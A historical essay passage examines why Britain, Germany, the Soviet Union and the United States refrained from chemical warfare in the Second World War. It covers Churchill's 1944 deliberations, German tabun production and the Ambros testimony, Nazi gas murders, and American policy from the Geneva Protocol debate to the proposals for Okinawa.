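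Their main reason was that starting chemical or biological warfare would not decide the war or much affect its length, which answered Churchill's second condition. According to the Herald, they also expected gas to hinder the Allied advance and worried about condemnation abroad. Mustard stays on the ground, and in July 1944 the Allies were the ones trying to advance across it. The Germans had masks too, so gas would have slowed both armies when the Allies were winning without it.

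Churchill gave way grudgingly on 29 July. He wrote that he was not convinced but could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time", and he wanted the question raised again when things got worse. V-2 rockets began hitting London in September, though never on the scale he had feared, and Britain still did not use gas. According to a 1974 press report on Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the historian Roger Parkinson thought the planners might have decided differently if British work on "N", the code name for anthrax, had been a year more advanced.

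### Parsons and warriors

Historians disagree about which of Churchill's two groups of opponents mattered. Lewis (2013), a British MP who has written a history of wartime planning, argues in *Churchill and Gas*, a letter to *The Times*, that only the warriors did. He was answering the journalist Ben Macintyre, who had written that a taboo dissuaded Churchill in 1944. Lewis notes that the staff report excluded all moral considerations and rejected gas on military grounds. He concludes that mutual deterrence entirely explains both sides' restraint and that the Protocol had virtually no effect.

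Lewis is right about the report, but it is weaker evidence than he thinks. Churchill had told the planners to leave morality out and to keep clear of "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so the report can't show whether they had moral objections. Henderson certainly had them in 1940, when he was under no such instructions, and Churchill evidently thought that there were still officers like him in 1944.

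The Protocol had some effect in 1940, as a promise rather than as binding law. The Director of Home Defence wanted Britain to keep its pledge because the harm from breaking it would outweigh the advantage of surprise. In 1944 the law hardly came into the discussion. Nobody needed the reservation to justify the existing policy, and those who wanted to go beyond that policy seem not to have cared that the reservation did not permit it.

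Deterrence alone does not explain the 1944 decision well either. Churchill believed Britain had a twentyfold advantage, and retaliation was a smaller threat than in 1940. The chiefs' main objection was that gas would not win the war any sooner. They might have taken a different view if the outcome had been in doubt. Overy, in his EuropeNow review, suspects that Britain and the United States would have risked world opinion if they had thought it necessary. Schmidt goes further and argues that shortages would not have stopped the Allies if the military situation had required gas. He rejects the historian Edward Spiers's view that a lack of preparedness was a main reason for non-use. Events in the summer of 1940 partly support Schmidt, since Churchill responded to a shortage by ordering more gas. But the Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether the twelve squadrons would have used it.

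The norm against gas may have influenced the question Churchill asked more than the answer he received. He called the rule a silly convention, yet he would not use gas unless it saved the country or shortened the war by a year. Nobody applied that test to incendiary raids, which killed far more people than mustard gas was likely to. Fear of retaliation could explain part of the difference, since Germany was already bombing London but had not used gas. It is harder to explain why the same fear had not stopped the bombing of cities, which both sides had also promised in September 1939 not to start.

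## Germany and the Soviet Union: nerve agents and the Eastern Front

Germany was the only country with nerve agents in the Second World War, and it surrendered without using them in battle. Nerve agents stop the body from controlling its muscles, including those used for breathing, and can kill within minutes. Churchill estimated in July 1944 that Britain could deliver 20 tons of gas for every ton it received, but he did not account for nerve agents, of which Germany had already made thousands of tonnes.

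### Tabun, sarin and the Dyhernfurth plant

In 1934 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, began looking for a way to kill aphids. His work led to the nerve agent tabun. The army's ordnance office heard about it in 1935 and was testing its military value a year later. In 1938 Schrader found sarin, which is more lethal than tabun.

The army had its tabun plant built at Dyhernfurth (now Brzeg Dolny, Poland), on the Oder near Breslau. Anorgana, an IG Farben subsidiary, ran it. Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director who also managed Anorgana, testified at the postwar trial of IG Farben's managers that the German state owned the plant and was its customer, so tabun could not make a profit (*Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, Mazal Library).

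Concentration camp prisoners did some of the most dangerous work. WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland* describes two subcamps of Gross-Rosen there, one for prisoners who filled bombs and shells with tabun and a larger one, opened in 1943, for the expansion of the plant. Schmaltz (2017) found in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* that the prisoners had too little protection and that their health suffered severely. One of them, Tadeusz Karol, testified that he had to enter the filling station without protective gear to check for contamination. He collapsed, and an injection of atropine saved his life. Accidents were frequent, even among the German workers, and some were fatal.

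Dyhernfurth made 12,753 tonnes of tabun between June 1942 and January 1945, or about 400 tonnes a month. Germany never made sarin on that scale. A pilot plant produced about half a tonne, and a factory at Falkenhagen, east of Berlin, designed to make 500 tonnes a month, was still unfinished when the front approached in February 1945. The chemical company BASF, a successor of IG Farben, lists sarin among Dyhernfurth's products in *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B*, but its German account, *Kampfstoffe und Zyklon B*, puts the start of the sarin plants at the end of the war.

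Germany produced 47,400 tonnes of chemical agents in the First World War and about 69,500 tonnes in the Second, of which 30,148 tonnes were mustard gas. Much of the Second World War total went into weapons. British troops found more than 760,000 filled gas shells and rockets at one depot near Munster, in northern Germany, and 131,000 bombs at an air force depot nearby. American troops collected about 1.65 million chemical shells and mines at St. Georgen in Bavaria. The British mistook some of the bombs at Munster for sarin weapons because they had three green rings, the marking for tabun.

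### The meeting of 15 May 1943

In May 1943 the armaments ministry summoned Ambros, who had recently become head of a committee of industrialists on chemical warfare agents, to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Gas was the last item at an armaments conference there, and the discussion lasted about an hour. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, attended with his official Walther Schieber, representatives of the General Staff and several other industrialists.

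Speer and Schieber spoke first about the military situation. Ambros then showed a table of how much of each gas the General Staff wanted, how much Germany was making and how much it had in stock. Hitler was disappointed because Germany could not meet even half of the requirement for most types. He asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with better supplies of the main raw material could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany.

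Hitler accepted this, but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. In testimony printed by Mazal Library, Ambros recalled replying that he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad". He told Hitler that tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902 and that there were patents on sarin. He added that if Germany used these agents, other countries could very soon copy them and make them in much larger quantities, according to a page of the testimony also available on the website PHDN.

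By his own account, Ambros's argument was about what the Allies could learn and how fast they could produce tabun. Later accounts often turn this into a claim that they already had it. His argument resembles Viviani's at the League in 1920 that any country with a big chemical industry had most of what it needed to make gas.

### Did Ambros mislead Hitler?

Some of what Ambros told Hitler seems to have been false. Frank Dinan, an American chemistry professor interviewed in HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. He also says that IG Farben's patent was secret, so foreign chemists could not have read it, and that Ambros, a member of the company's board, must have known this. Dinan concludes that Ambros deliberately misled Hitler, and that Speer had brought him along so they could both argue against using gas.

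The literature search is good evidence that tabun was not public knowledge, but weaker evidence of what Ambros believed. He may have been thinking of older work on related compounds, or have assumed that a secret patent would not stay secret for long. His presence also has an ordinary explanation, since he headed the committee on the subject under discussion.

The evidence for the conversation itself is thin. Ambros described it as a defendant at the IG Farben trial of 1947–48, more than four years afterwards. In April 1947 he had given an affidavit on chemical warfare agents for another Nuremberg trial, according to Harvard Law School Library's *Otto Ambros*. He had good reason to present himself as having helped prevent a gas war. The court sentenced him to eight years in prison for his part in IG Farben's use of slave labour.

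HistoryNet attributes the story to Speer's memoirs, which would make Speer a second witness. But the lines it quotes match Ambros's testimony almost word for word, so there may be only one account. Speer did not mention the meeting earlier, when the American prosecutor Robert Jackson questioned him about gas at Nuremberg in June 1946. HistoryNet also states that Hitler abruptly left the room, but this is not in Ambros's testimony. Ambros remembered a discussion of an army plan to expand tabun production, which was supposed to go ahead but lapsed a few months later.

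Histories of the nerve agents often say that German analysts noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on certain insecticides and suspected that the Americans were hiding nerve agents, when the real secret was DDT. This is plausible, because it would have been hard to tell from the missing papers alone what was being censored. But Ambros did not cite this suspicion as a reason for his warning, and it is unclear whether anyone told Hitler about it.

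The Allies had no nerve agent, so if Hitler believed Ambros's warning, a mistaken belief helped to deter him. It is unclear how much the warning mattered. Ambros's lawyer asked him whether Hitler had seemed to want to use gas, and he answered, "No, Hitler himself did not", but added that people around Hitler did. If that is true, the warning only confirmed a preference Hitler already had.

Hitler could also have been deterred without the false belief that the Allies could copy tabun. Britain had hundreds of thousands of gas bombs by 1944, and a German monopoly on tabun would not have protected German cities from mustard gas. The false belief is most likely to have mattered where a surprise attack might have decided a battle before the Allies could reply. Dinan's example is Normandy, where half a million Allied troops were crowded onto a narrow beachhead a year after the meeting. A leader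 who thought his enemy could not copy tabun might have been more tempted to attack them.

### Other reasons for German restraint

The most common explanation for why Germany did not use gas early in the war is that it was not ready. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, argues that many of the newest agents were not yet available in usable weapons when the war began. Germany then gave gas a lower priority because its conventional weapons were succeeding and raw materials were increasingly short. He treats these reasons as separate from the fear of Allied retaliation, which he thinks strongly influenced at least the armed forces.

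The production record partly supports this. Germany's largest mustard gas plant, at Ammendorf near Halle, began making the finished product only in May 1938. Tabun production at Dyhernfurth started in June 1942, so Germany had no nerve agent in quantity when it invaded France or the Soviet Union. But Ammendorf had to interrupt production in August and November 1940 because it ran out of storage space. Germany was therefore not short of mustard gas that autumn, when British intelligence judged that it could start gas warfare whenever it liked. It was probably unready for a long gas war on the scale its General Staff had in mind, but that does not mean it was unable to use gas at all.

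Gas was also poorly suited to Germany's early tactics. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* points out that infantry followed quickly behind tanks and aircraft, and that mustard gas would have contaminated the ground the infantry had to cross. This explains German restraint in 1940 and 1941 well, but from 1943 the German army was mostly retreating, and contaminated ground would have delayed its enemies more than itself. In July 1944 the British chiefs of staff warned Churchill that gas would slow the Allied advance. If Germany's reliance on rapid advance had been the main obstacle, it should have become more willing to use gas as the war went on.

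Shortages of raw materials lasted longer. In the business year 1942–43 Ammendorf could make one of its main ingredients for only five months, and it produced almost no ordinary mustard gas. Low demand was also part of the problem, since the plant's bomb-filling works stood idle for all but one month of that year because nobody had ordered any bombs. Over the whole war Germany made about fourteen times as much explosive as gas. An army that expected to need gas soon would probably have given it a larger share of the chemical industry.

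According to The National Interest, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, gave another explanation at Nuremberg. The German army depended heavily on horses to move supplies, so Allied retaliation with gas would have crippled its transport. This weakness was real, and it grew more serious as the Allies came to rely on motor vehicles. But Göring was speaking after the defeat, and this explanation was less embarrassing for him than one based on his air force's failure to protect German cities.

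Speer explained Germany's restraint mainly by Allied air power. In the Nuremberg trial record, Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, he said that no military leader favoured gas. He said those with any sense thought it "utterly insane", because the Allies controlled the air and would quickly bring catastrophe on unprotected German cities. This explanation best fits the last two years of the war. In 1940 Germany had the stronger bomber force within reach of enemy cities, yet it did not use gas on London. At the time it hoped to win without gas, and the British could still have retaliated.

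Many people have connected Hitler's restraint with a British mustard gas attack in Belgium that temporarily blinded him in October 1918. The article on sarin finds little or no solid evidence that the attack affected his decisions 20 years later. Even if it left him with a dislike of gas, he insisted in late 1944 that production continue, and by then his regime had murdered great numbers of people with gas.

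### The pressure to use gas, 1944–45

The strongest advocates of using gas were Nazi party leaders. Ambros and Speer both named Robert Ley, the head of the German Labour Front, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Martin Bormann, the head of Hitler's party office. Ambros testified that the advocates of gas tried again in August 1944, when Speer sent for him. He gave the same technical opinion as before, Speer agreed, and the proposal failed. By his own account, Ambros knew none of the three men and never spoke to Hitler after May 1943, so he can only have known their views second-hand.

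Speer told the court that pressure to use nerve agents grew in the autumn of 1944, as Germany's position worsened. Ley, Goebbels and their associates had told him they wanted to use tabun and sarin, which they believed would have an extraordinary effect. Speer shared this belief and claimed that no mask gave any protection. In fact, a good mask keeps nerve agent vapour out of the lungs, although the agent can also enter through the skin.

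Speer said he wrote to Hitler in October 1944 asking for permission to stop gas production, arguing that other industries urgently needed the ingredients after the air raids. Hitler replied at once that production must continue under all circumstances. Speer cut off the supplies anyway in November, and said production had ended by January 1945.

It isn't clear how much credit Speer deserves for ending production. Dyhernfurth made tabun until January 1945, when the Soviet winter offensive reached the Oder, so the Red Army may have done as much as he did to stop it. His claim that three factories had been working at full speed until November is also doubtful, because the large sarin plants were not running. After Soviet troops overran Dyhernfurth, German troops mounted an operation in early February to destroy the tabun left there, according to WW2 Aerial Recon Studies.

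The letter is the most useful part of Speer's evidence. If he described it correctly, it is a wartime document in which a minister argued against making gas on grounds of supply, without appealing to law, morality or the danger of retaliation. He may have chosen this argument for tactical reasons, since a moral one was unlikely to persuade Hitler. But the letter is not evidence that anyone at Hitler's headquarters could hope to win a dispute by citing the Geneva Protocol.

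When Jackson suggested in court that Speer had opposed gas for the same reason as the soldiers, because Germany would get the worst of it, Speer answered that this was not his only reason. The war was clearly lost, he said, and Germany should commit no international crimes that others could hold against its people afterwards. He was on trial for such crimes, which is a reason to be sceptical. Even if he was sincere, he was mainly worried about punishment and reputation. The norm would then have restrained him because other countries believed in it, whether or not he did.

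Another attempt to remove the legal restraints followed the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Speer said Goebbels proposed withdrawing from the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war. In testimony a day earlier, also published by Harvard Law School Library, Speer described a memorandum from Goebbels proposing to fight on without regard to any international agreement. Goebbels's state secretary had told Speer that Hitler approved the idea and the military leaders blocked it. Speer had no direct knowledge that the plan included gas, although he knew the same circle had been discussing gas.

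Jackson also brought up Speer's attempt in mid-February 1945 to obtain poison gas for assassinating Hitler, Bormann and Goebbels. The plan came to nothing.

### Soviet gas and the Eastern Front

Much less is known about Soviet stocks than about German ones, because Allied troops captured Germany's depots, factories and company records and questioned the people who had run the programme, whereas nobody captured the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union certainly had a gas programme, although The National Interest claims it did not. Schmaltz describes how the German army and the Red Army secretly collaborated on chemical weapons in the years before Hitler came to power. The Versailles ban gave Germany good reason to do part of the work abroad, and the Soviet Union gained access to German expertise. Each army therefore had direct evidence that the other took gas seriously.

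On paper, Soviet policy was to use gas only in retaliation. Read literally, the 1928 reservation had already freed the Soviet Union to use gas on Germany because of Japan's conduct in China, but the Soviet government never acted on that argument. Stalin's choice of decontaminants over British mustard gas in 1942 suggests that his government was worried about its protection against gas and had no plan to start a gas war, though it is weak evidence of the size of Soviet stocks.

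The Red Army also had practical reasons not to use gas first. In 1941 and 1942 it was retreating through its own country, and gas would have fallen on Soviet towns. Later it was advancing, and contaminated ground would have slowed it down. It had more to gain from British and American aid than from gas, and using gas first would have broken the terms of Churchill's promise to help.

Respect for treaties is a poor explanation for why the German army did not use gas widely against Soviet soldiers, because the German government ignored much of the law of war on the Eastern Front. Speer admitted under questioning that Germany did not attach the same value to the Geneva Convention for Russian prisoners as for others.

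Fear of Soviet retaliation is a better explanation, but it was probably weaker than fear of Britain. The National Interest argues that Soviet aircraft could not get through German air defences in strength, so only Britain could threaten German cities with gas, and that the British stockpile may have saved untold numbers of Soviet soldiers. That is plausible from the spring of 1942, when Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would retaliate, but the promise cannot explain why Germany did not use gas in the first nine months of the invasion. For most of that time the Germans expected to win quickly, and they had no tabun in quantity until a month after Churchill's public warning. Military failure and a large stock of nerve agent might have tempted Germany to use gas in the east, but these conditions arose only after the British threat was in place.

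### Jasło and Adzhimushkay

A few incidents may have broken the rule against using chemical weapons. On 8 September 1939 retreating Polish troops blew up a bridge at Jasło, in southern Poland, with mustard gas mines. Schmaltz describes this as an accident in which the troops mistook the mines for ordinary explosives. The gas injured 14 German soldiers, two of whom died.

Germany sent chemical warfare experts to investigate, and one of them, Wolfgang Wirth, wrote a report dated 16 September. In its note to Britain that month, Germany had reserved its freedom to act if the enemy broke the rules. Jasło gave it an excuse to claim a breach, but it did not use gas in reply. It was winning easily and did not need an excuse. The incident shows a risk of allowing states to keep weapons they may not use. Poland had promised never to use gas first and apparently did not mean to, but its army had mustard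 gas in the field during a retreat.

The dispute about the Adzhimushkay quarries is more serious. After the Germans took Kerch, in eastern Crimea, in May 1942, Soviet soldiers and civilians took refuge in the quarry tunnels outside the city, and some held out for months. Soviet accounts say that the Germans forced poison gas into the tunnels. The alternative explanation is that they used smoke, which can also kill in a confined space, so deaths by suffocation do not show which they used.

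Wartime reports were also confused. Time reported during the war that the Red Army had accused Germany of using gas in the Kerch campaign and that Berlin had denied it. *Liquid Air in German Shells* (1942), an article in the American intelligence bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, relayed a claim that the Germans at Kerch had fired a powerful new explosive whose pressure wave collapsed the lungs, so its victims seemed to have been gassed. Lone Sentry, a website that reproduces the bulletin, warns that such wartime information may be incomplete or inaccurate. Some of the accusations from Kerch may have described the effects of blast, and these reports concerned the wider battle, not specifically the quarries.

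The legal position would have depended on the substance used. The British view in 1930 was that the Protocol did not cover smoke screens, but a lawyer could have argued that smoke meant to suffocate people in a tunnel was an asphyxiating gas. Neither ally treated the incident as grounds for retaliation. When Churchill repeated his warning in April 1943, he was still threatening to respond to a future German attack, so he evidently did not think Kerch had met his condition. A local incident in a besieged quarry was also a poor reason to begin a general gas war, especially for an alliance with its own cities to protect.

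### Gas in the camps

In 1941 Nazi Germany began murdering people with Zyklon B, a pesticide that releases hydrogen cyanide, in the gas chambers of its concentration camps. According to BASF's history, Zyklon B killed far more than one million people, most of them Jews. The SS and their helpers murdered many others with carbon monoxide in camps such as Treblinka and Sobibor, and German officials had earlier used gas to kill disabled people. IG Farben, which made tabun for the army, also owned 42.5 per cent of the company that sold Zyklon B.

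Some of this happened near the disputed battlefield at Kerch. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, describes how a German murder squad took Jews from the city prison to an anti-tank trench near Adzhimushkay and shot them. According to German and Soviet testimony, the killers suffocated some of the victims in gas vans on the way.

Doctors also used war gases on prisoners. Schmaltz shows that the mustard injuries at Jasło led directly to experiments at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp in the autumn of 1939. On 13 October camp doctors put mustard on the arms of 23 prisoners to test treatments for the burns. In a second series they burned eight more and deliberately infected the wounds of some of them with bacteria. The infected prisoners developed blood poisoning, and none of the treatments worked. Doctors carried out other gas experiments at the Natzweiler and Neuengamme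 camps.

According to the record of the IG Farben trial, "so far as is known poison gas was never used in World War II" (Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*). This overlooks Japan's use of gas in China, and it is defensible for Germany only if "used" means used in battle. Historians usually treat the gas chambers separately from chemical warfare. Schmaltz leaves them out of his study of chemical weapons research because hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide disperse too quickly in the open to be useful as war gases. This is reasonable for a history of weapons, but the murders are still evidence about whether the German leadership shared the norm against gas.

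They make it very hard to believe that Hitler or the SS felt any moral revulsion at killing people with gas. A defender of the norm could answer that it, like the Protocol, covered only warfare between states, and that a government might keep to the customs of war with its enemies while murdering people under its control. Some German officers may have thought this way. However, Legro writes that the army had no qualms about adding gas to its arsenal, and Speer said the generals opposed using it because they feared for German cities.

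The treatment of Soviet soldiers also counts against the defence. Nazi leaders regarded them as racially inferior, and the German army let enormous numbers of them die in captivity. If the regime had kept to the norm only towards enemies it respected, it would have had no reason to spare them. Yet the German army made no general use of gas against Soviet troops in the field, where it risked retaliation from the Soviet Union and an ally. Soviet prisoners of war, who could not retaliate, were among the first people the SS murdered with Zyklon B at Auschwitz.

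## The United States: a non-party that promised not to strike first

The United States made more gas during the Second World War than Germany, Britain or Japan, and the Geneva Protocol did not bind it. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that Americans would not use gas first, but he or his successor could have withdrawn that promise at any time. By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas. If fear of retaliation alone had held the United States back, its restraint should have ended then, and several American generals wanted it to end.

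### Why the Senate sent the Protocol back

President Coolidge submitted the Protocol to the Senate on 12 January 1926. Its supporters expected no trouble, because the Senate had approved the 1922 Washington treaty, which had almost the same wording on gas, without a dissenting vote. According to *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969), the administration did almost nothing to prepare its case or win public support.

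The opposition was much better organised and centred on the Chemical Warfare Service, the Army branch responsible for gas. Burt, Nerlich and colleagues (1977), in *Evaluation of Chemical Warfare Policy Alternatives*, a study for the Pentagon, describe how the Army's leaders tried to close the service after the armistice and how Congress made it permanent in 1920 over their objections. The chemical industry, which wanted protection from German competitors, had lobbied hard for the service. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon writes in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (1996) that General Amos Fries, the service's chief from 1920 to 1929, saw disarmament as a communist plot. Fries could count on support from the American Legion and other veterans' groups, the American Chemical Society and friends in Congress.

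The armed forces were divided. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, wanted nations to abolish chemical warfare "as abhorrent to civilization", according to The New York Review of Books. EBSCO, an online reference service, lists the War Department among the Protocol's supporters. Burt and colleagues instead report that the department had come to oppose any limit except a ban on gassing cities and non-combatants, and that its representatives at Geneva had protested against the draft. Both accounts may be partly right, since the Army's acting chief of staff had accepted the American proposal that his department disliked.

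Opponents claimed that gas was humane, often citing a statistic that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3 per cent of gas casualties. In 1926 the American Legion called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare" (Price, 2013, *The World's Red Line*). The low death rate was real, but it depended on masks and medical care, as the far deadlier attack at Yichang later suggested.

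During the Senate debate, James Reed asked whether, in a war with "some Central American country", it would not be more merciful to disable the enemy temporarily with tear gas than to blow them up. William Borah, the treaty's floor manager, replied that men put to sleep would be ready to fight again the next day unless somebody took them prisoner. Baxter and Buergenthal reproduce the exchange to show that senators on both sides thought the Protocol covered tear gas in war.

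Other opponents argued that governments would ignore the Protocol in wartime, and that ratifying it would deprive the United States of the right to prepare for chemical warfare. The text did not restrict preparation, however. France had also ratified seven months earlier with a release clause, which the Senate could have copied. On 7 December 1926 the secretary of state assured the American Chemical Society in writing that all governments recognised the need to be "fully prepared as regards chemical warfare", whatever agreements they signed.

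Despite the letter, Borah, who also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, sent the Protocol back to the committee on 13 December, apparently because it lacked the votes to pass. It stayed there until President Truman withdrew it in 1947 along with other stalled treaties, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

Burt and colleagues conclude that the Senate had made it national policy to keep open the option of using gas first. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the Senate never voted on the treaty. Ratification needs a two-thirds majority of the senators voting, so the episode shows only that a determined minority could block it.

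### Permission to use gas, but little gas to use

The State Department held that the United States was morally bound not to use gas first, because the country had proposed and ratified the Washington treaty. Pershing, then the Army's chief of staff, went further. In December 1922 he refused to let a corps commander include gas in a war plan, and he doubted that the country would use it even in retaliation.

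American officials worked out a more settled position for the disarmament conference of 1932. Henry Stimson, then secretary of state, and General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's chief of staff, both favoured a simple ban on use and rejected a ban on possession. Stimson's department argued that every further condition, such as a ban on peacetime manufacture, would lead first to suspicion, then to evasion, and finally to demands for international control. It instructed the American delegation to reject any obligation to stop making gas or destroy stocks. Roosevelt accepted a British plan in 1933 that would also have banned preparation for gas warfare, but the conference never adopted it.

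The armed forces' policy soon moved away from the ban. On 17 October 1934 the Joint Board, which coordinated Army and Navy planning, authorised the use of gas "from the inception of hostilities", subject to any treaty that bound both the United States and its enemy. The Joint Board's 1938 plan for war with Japan reportedly contained the same authorisation. The only evidence for this is a blog post, *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare*, which quotes the phrase and cites Moon's article. The wording matches the 1934 policy, so the planners probably copied it without considering gas specifically for Japan. Even so, the plan would have allowed the use of gas from the start of the war, because neither country had ratified the Protocol and the treaty exception therefore did not apply.

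The plan could not have been carried out because in the mid-1930s the Chemical Warfare Service had only about 500 Army personnel and an average annual budget of $1.5 million. The Joint Board had apparently consulted neither the State Department nor the White House, and Roosevelt hated gas warfare. In 1937 he vetoed a bill to rename the service the Chemical Corps because he did not want to dignify it, and said he hoped the government could one day abolish it.

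### Roosevelt's promises

Shortly after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed that the United States publicly commit itself to the Protocol's rule. The historian Barton Bernstein, in American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), describes a unilateral declaration, while Burt and colleagues describe an offer to exchange pledges with Japan, like those Britain, France and Germany had exchanged in 1939. The Navy agreed, but Stimson, now secretary of war, refused. He argued that only fear of American retaliation would deter the Axis and that the best policy for the moment was "to keep our mouths tight shut". He worried that a public debate would delay gas production and make the country look weak, and he knew that the country was not ready to retaliate.

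On 5 June 1942 Roosevelt warned Japan that if it kept using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". The State Department wrote the warning, apparently without consulting the War and Navy Departments, which could have pointed out that the country lacked the means to retaliate. The government had also not settled who could order retaliation. The Army's chief of staff and the commander of the fleet had held that authority since April, and it passed to the president only in November.

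In a broader statement on 8 June 1943, Roosevelt promised that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas unless its enemies used it first. He said "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, echoing the Washington treaty of 1922. He promised the fullest possible retaliation against munition centres, seaports and other military objectives throughout the territory of any Axis power that used gas on any ally.

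Roosevelt's statement put the United States in much the same position as Britain under its reservation. But Britain was bound to other governments by treaty, while Roosevelt had made a public promise that no other government could enforce.

Japan offered a promise in return early in 1944. On 30 January Hanson Baldwin, the military correspondent of The New York Times, suggested that American opinion might be turning in favour of using gas. The Japanese apparently took his article for an official trial balloon. In February they sent a message through the Swiss government and the Vatican's representative, denying that they had used gas in the current war and promising not to use it as long as the Allies also refrained. Washington acknowledged the message in March and referred Tokyo to Roosevelt's 1943 statement. The denial was false, since Japan had used gas against Chinese forces. Even so,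 the two major powers outside the Protocol had reached an understanding very close to the no-first-use pact among its parties.

### The American stockpile

Congress gave the Chemical Warfare Service a billion dollars in 1942, and its staff grew to more than 60,000. Part of the money paid for incendiary bombs and flamethrowers. American factories made about 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, more than all armies are thought to have used in the First World War. Bernstein puts German production at about 70,000 tons, British at 40,000 and Japanese at 7,500. American Heritage (1985), in its preview of his article, gives the American stockpile as 146,000 tons, which is hard to reconcile with the lower production figure.

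*The Chemical Warfare Service* (Kleber and Birdsell, 1966), the Army's official history, calls it a "great paradox" that the nation faced gas unprepared in the First World War and was prepared in the Second, when nobody used gas against it. American forces were prepared in Europe, where by 1944 they could probably have retaliated on the scale Roosevelt had promised, but they never were in the Pacific. Gas competed with other munitions for factories, storage and above all ships. In early 1945 the Central Pacific had 5 per cent of its authorised gas stocks. The Southwest Pacific had about half, but they were widely scattered, and the climate had probably damaged many of them.

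### Bari

Threatening to retaliate required keeping gas near the front, which was itself dangerous. The American ship *John Harvey* was waiting at Bari with a cargo of mustard bombs when more than 100 German bombers attacked the port on 2 December 1943. Most of the crew did not know about the cargo, according to The National Interest, and those who did died when the ship was destroyed.

Mustard mixed with the oil that covered the harbour, and sailors from other ships swam through it. Hospital staff did not know that gas was involved, so they treated the men for shock and cold and left many of them wrapped in blankets in their oily clothes. Undressing and washing them at once would have removed much of the mustard. Stewart Alexander, an American army doctor sent to investigate, had to work out the cause from the patients' injuries. More than 600 servicemen and merchant seamen had mustard injuries,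 and 83 of them died. Civilians in the town were also exposed, but nobody made a reliable count of them, and officials could not tell people how to treat the injuries without revealing the gas.

Dorsey's history, as reviewed in EuropeNow, describes how hard the Allies tried to conceal what had happened. They hid it from the enemy because they feared a German first strike, but much of the harm came from keeping it from their own doctors, which did nothing to mislead the Germans. The Protocol gave governments no reason to declare their stocks, and states that promised only to retaliate benefited from keeping them secret.

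### Tarawa and the fear for Normandy

Two weeks after Bari, Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked the Army to start using gas against Japan. American forces had just suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days while capturing Tarawa, a small Pacific atoll. Porter argued that American control of the air removed any danger of Japanese reprisals and that gas could shorten the war.

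Some newspapers supported using gas. The Washington Times-Herald ran an editorial headed "We Should Have Used Gas at Tarawa" and later another headed "You Can Cook 'Em Better with Gas". Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported that readers shuddered. It added that Americans were right to oppose gas but did so for the wrong reasons, because lurid writing had fed their imaginations. About 75 per cent of the public still opposed using gas first.

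Major General Thomas Handy of the Army's Operations Division turned Porter down on military grounds. He wrote that using gas in the Pacific could provoke Germany into using it in Europe, and that the landings in France would be difficult enough without giving the Germans an excuse to use gas on the beaches. The United States therefore could not rely on Japan's weakness, because Germany was the enemy best able to retaliate and the troops most exposed would be in Normandy.

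The difference in legal obligations also caused trouble between the Allies. Before D-Day, the British military chiefs worried that General Eisenhower's plan to use white phosphorus, which burns and makes smoke, could break the Protocol if it was used against soldiers. Only Britain was bound, but the Germans might retaliate against both. Eisenhower refused to give way, and the landings were over before the question reached Churchill. Baxter and Buergenthal class white phosphorus with incendiaries, which work mainly by fire and fall outside the Protocol, but the British chiefs feared how the Germans would see it.

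### Okinawa and the invasion of Japan

After very heavy casualties on Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa, a Japanese island that American troops invaded on 1 April. Popular histories often say that Roosevelt personally rejected a plan to gas Iwo Jima itself, but Bernstein's account contains no such plan, only Marshall's later proposal for Okinawa.

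Marshall said after the war that gas would have driven the inhabitants to a remote part of the island and kept Japanese soldiers in their masks for about a week. The soldiers would then have been too weak to resist much, and the Americans would have taken the island "with little loss of life". He said the main reason for dropping the idea was British fear that Germany, in its last weeks, would use gas in Europe. He may never have raised the idea with Roosevelt, since no record of such a conversation survives.

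Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Germany surrendered on 8 May. General Joseph Stilwell, the former attaché who had doubted China's claim of chlorine attacks, soon recommended gas for the invasion of Japan. He wrote that "we are not bound in any way not to use it". The Protocol did not bind the United States, but Stilwell's statement ignored Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first.

On 29 May Marshall proposed to Stimson using just enough gas, possibly mustard, to sicken the defenders of isolated strongpoints and weaken their resistance. He did not want to use the newest or most powerful agents. He thought gas no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. At the same meeting he was reluctant to use the atomic bomb on civilians and suggested a naval base as the first target. Although he was willing to break the rule against gas, he was trying to preserve the rule against killing civilians,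 which American air raids had already largely destroyed.

MacArthur, now commanding in the Pacific, was less careful and saw no reason not to use "any kind of gas" on Japan at once. Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy worried that the public would demand gas if casualties kept rising against an enemy dug into caves. According to Price, Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service called gas the most promising of all weapons against cave defences. In *Poison Gas*, a reply to a reader who had raised practical problems, Bernstein notes that the service's top officers pushed for gas with missionary zeal, while its lower ranks seem to have been warier.

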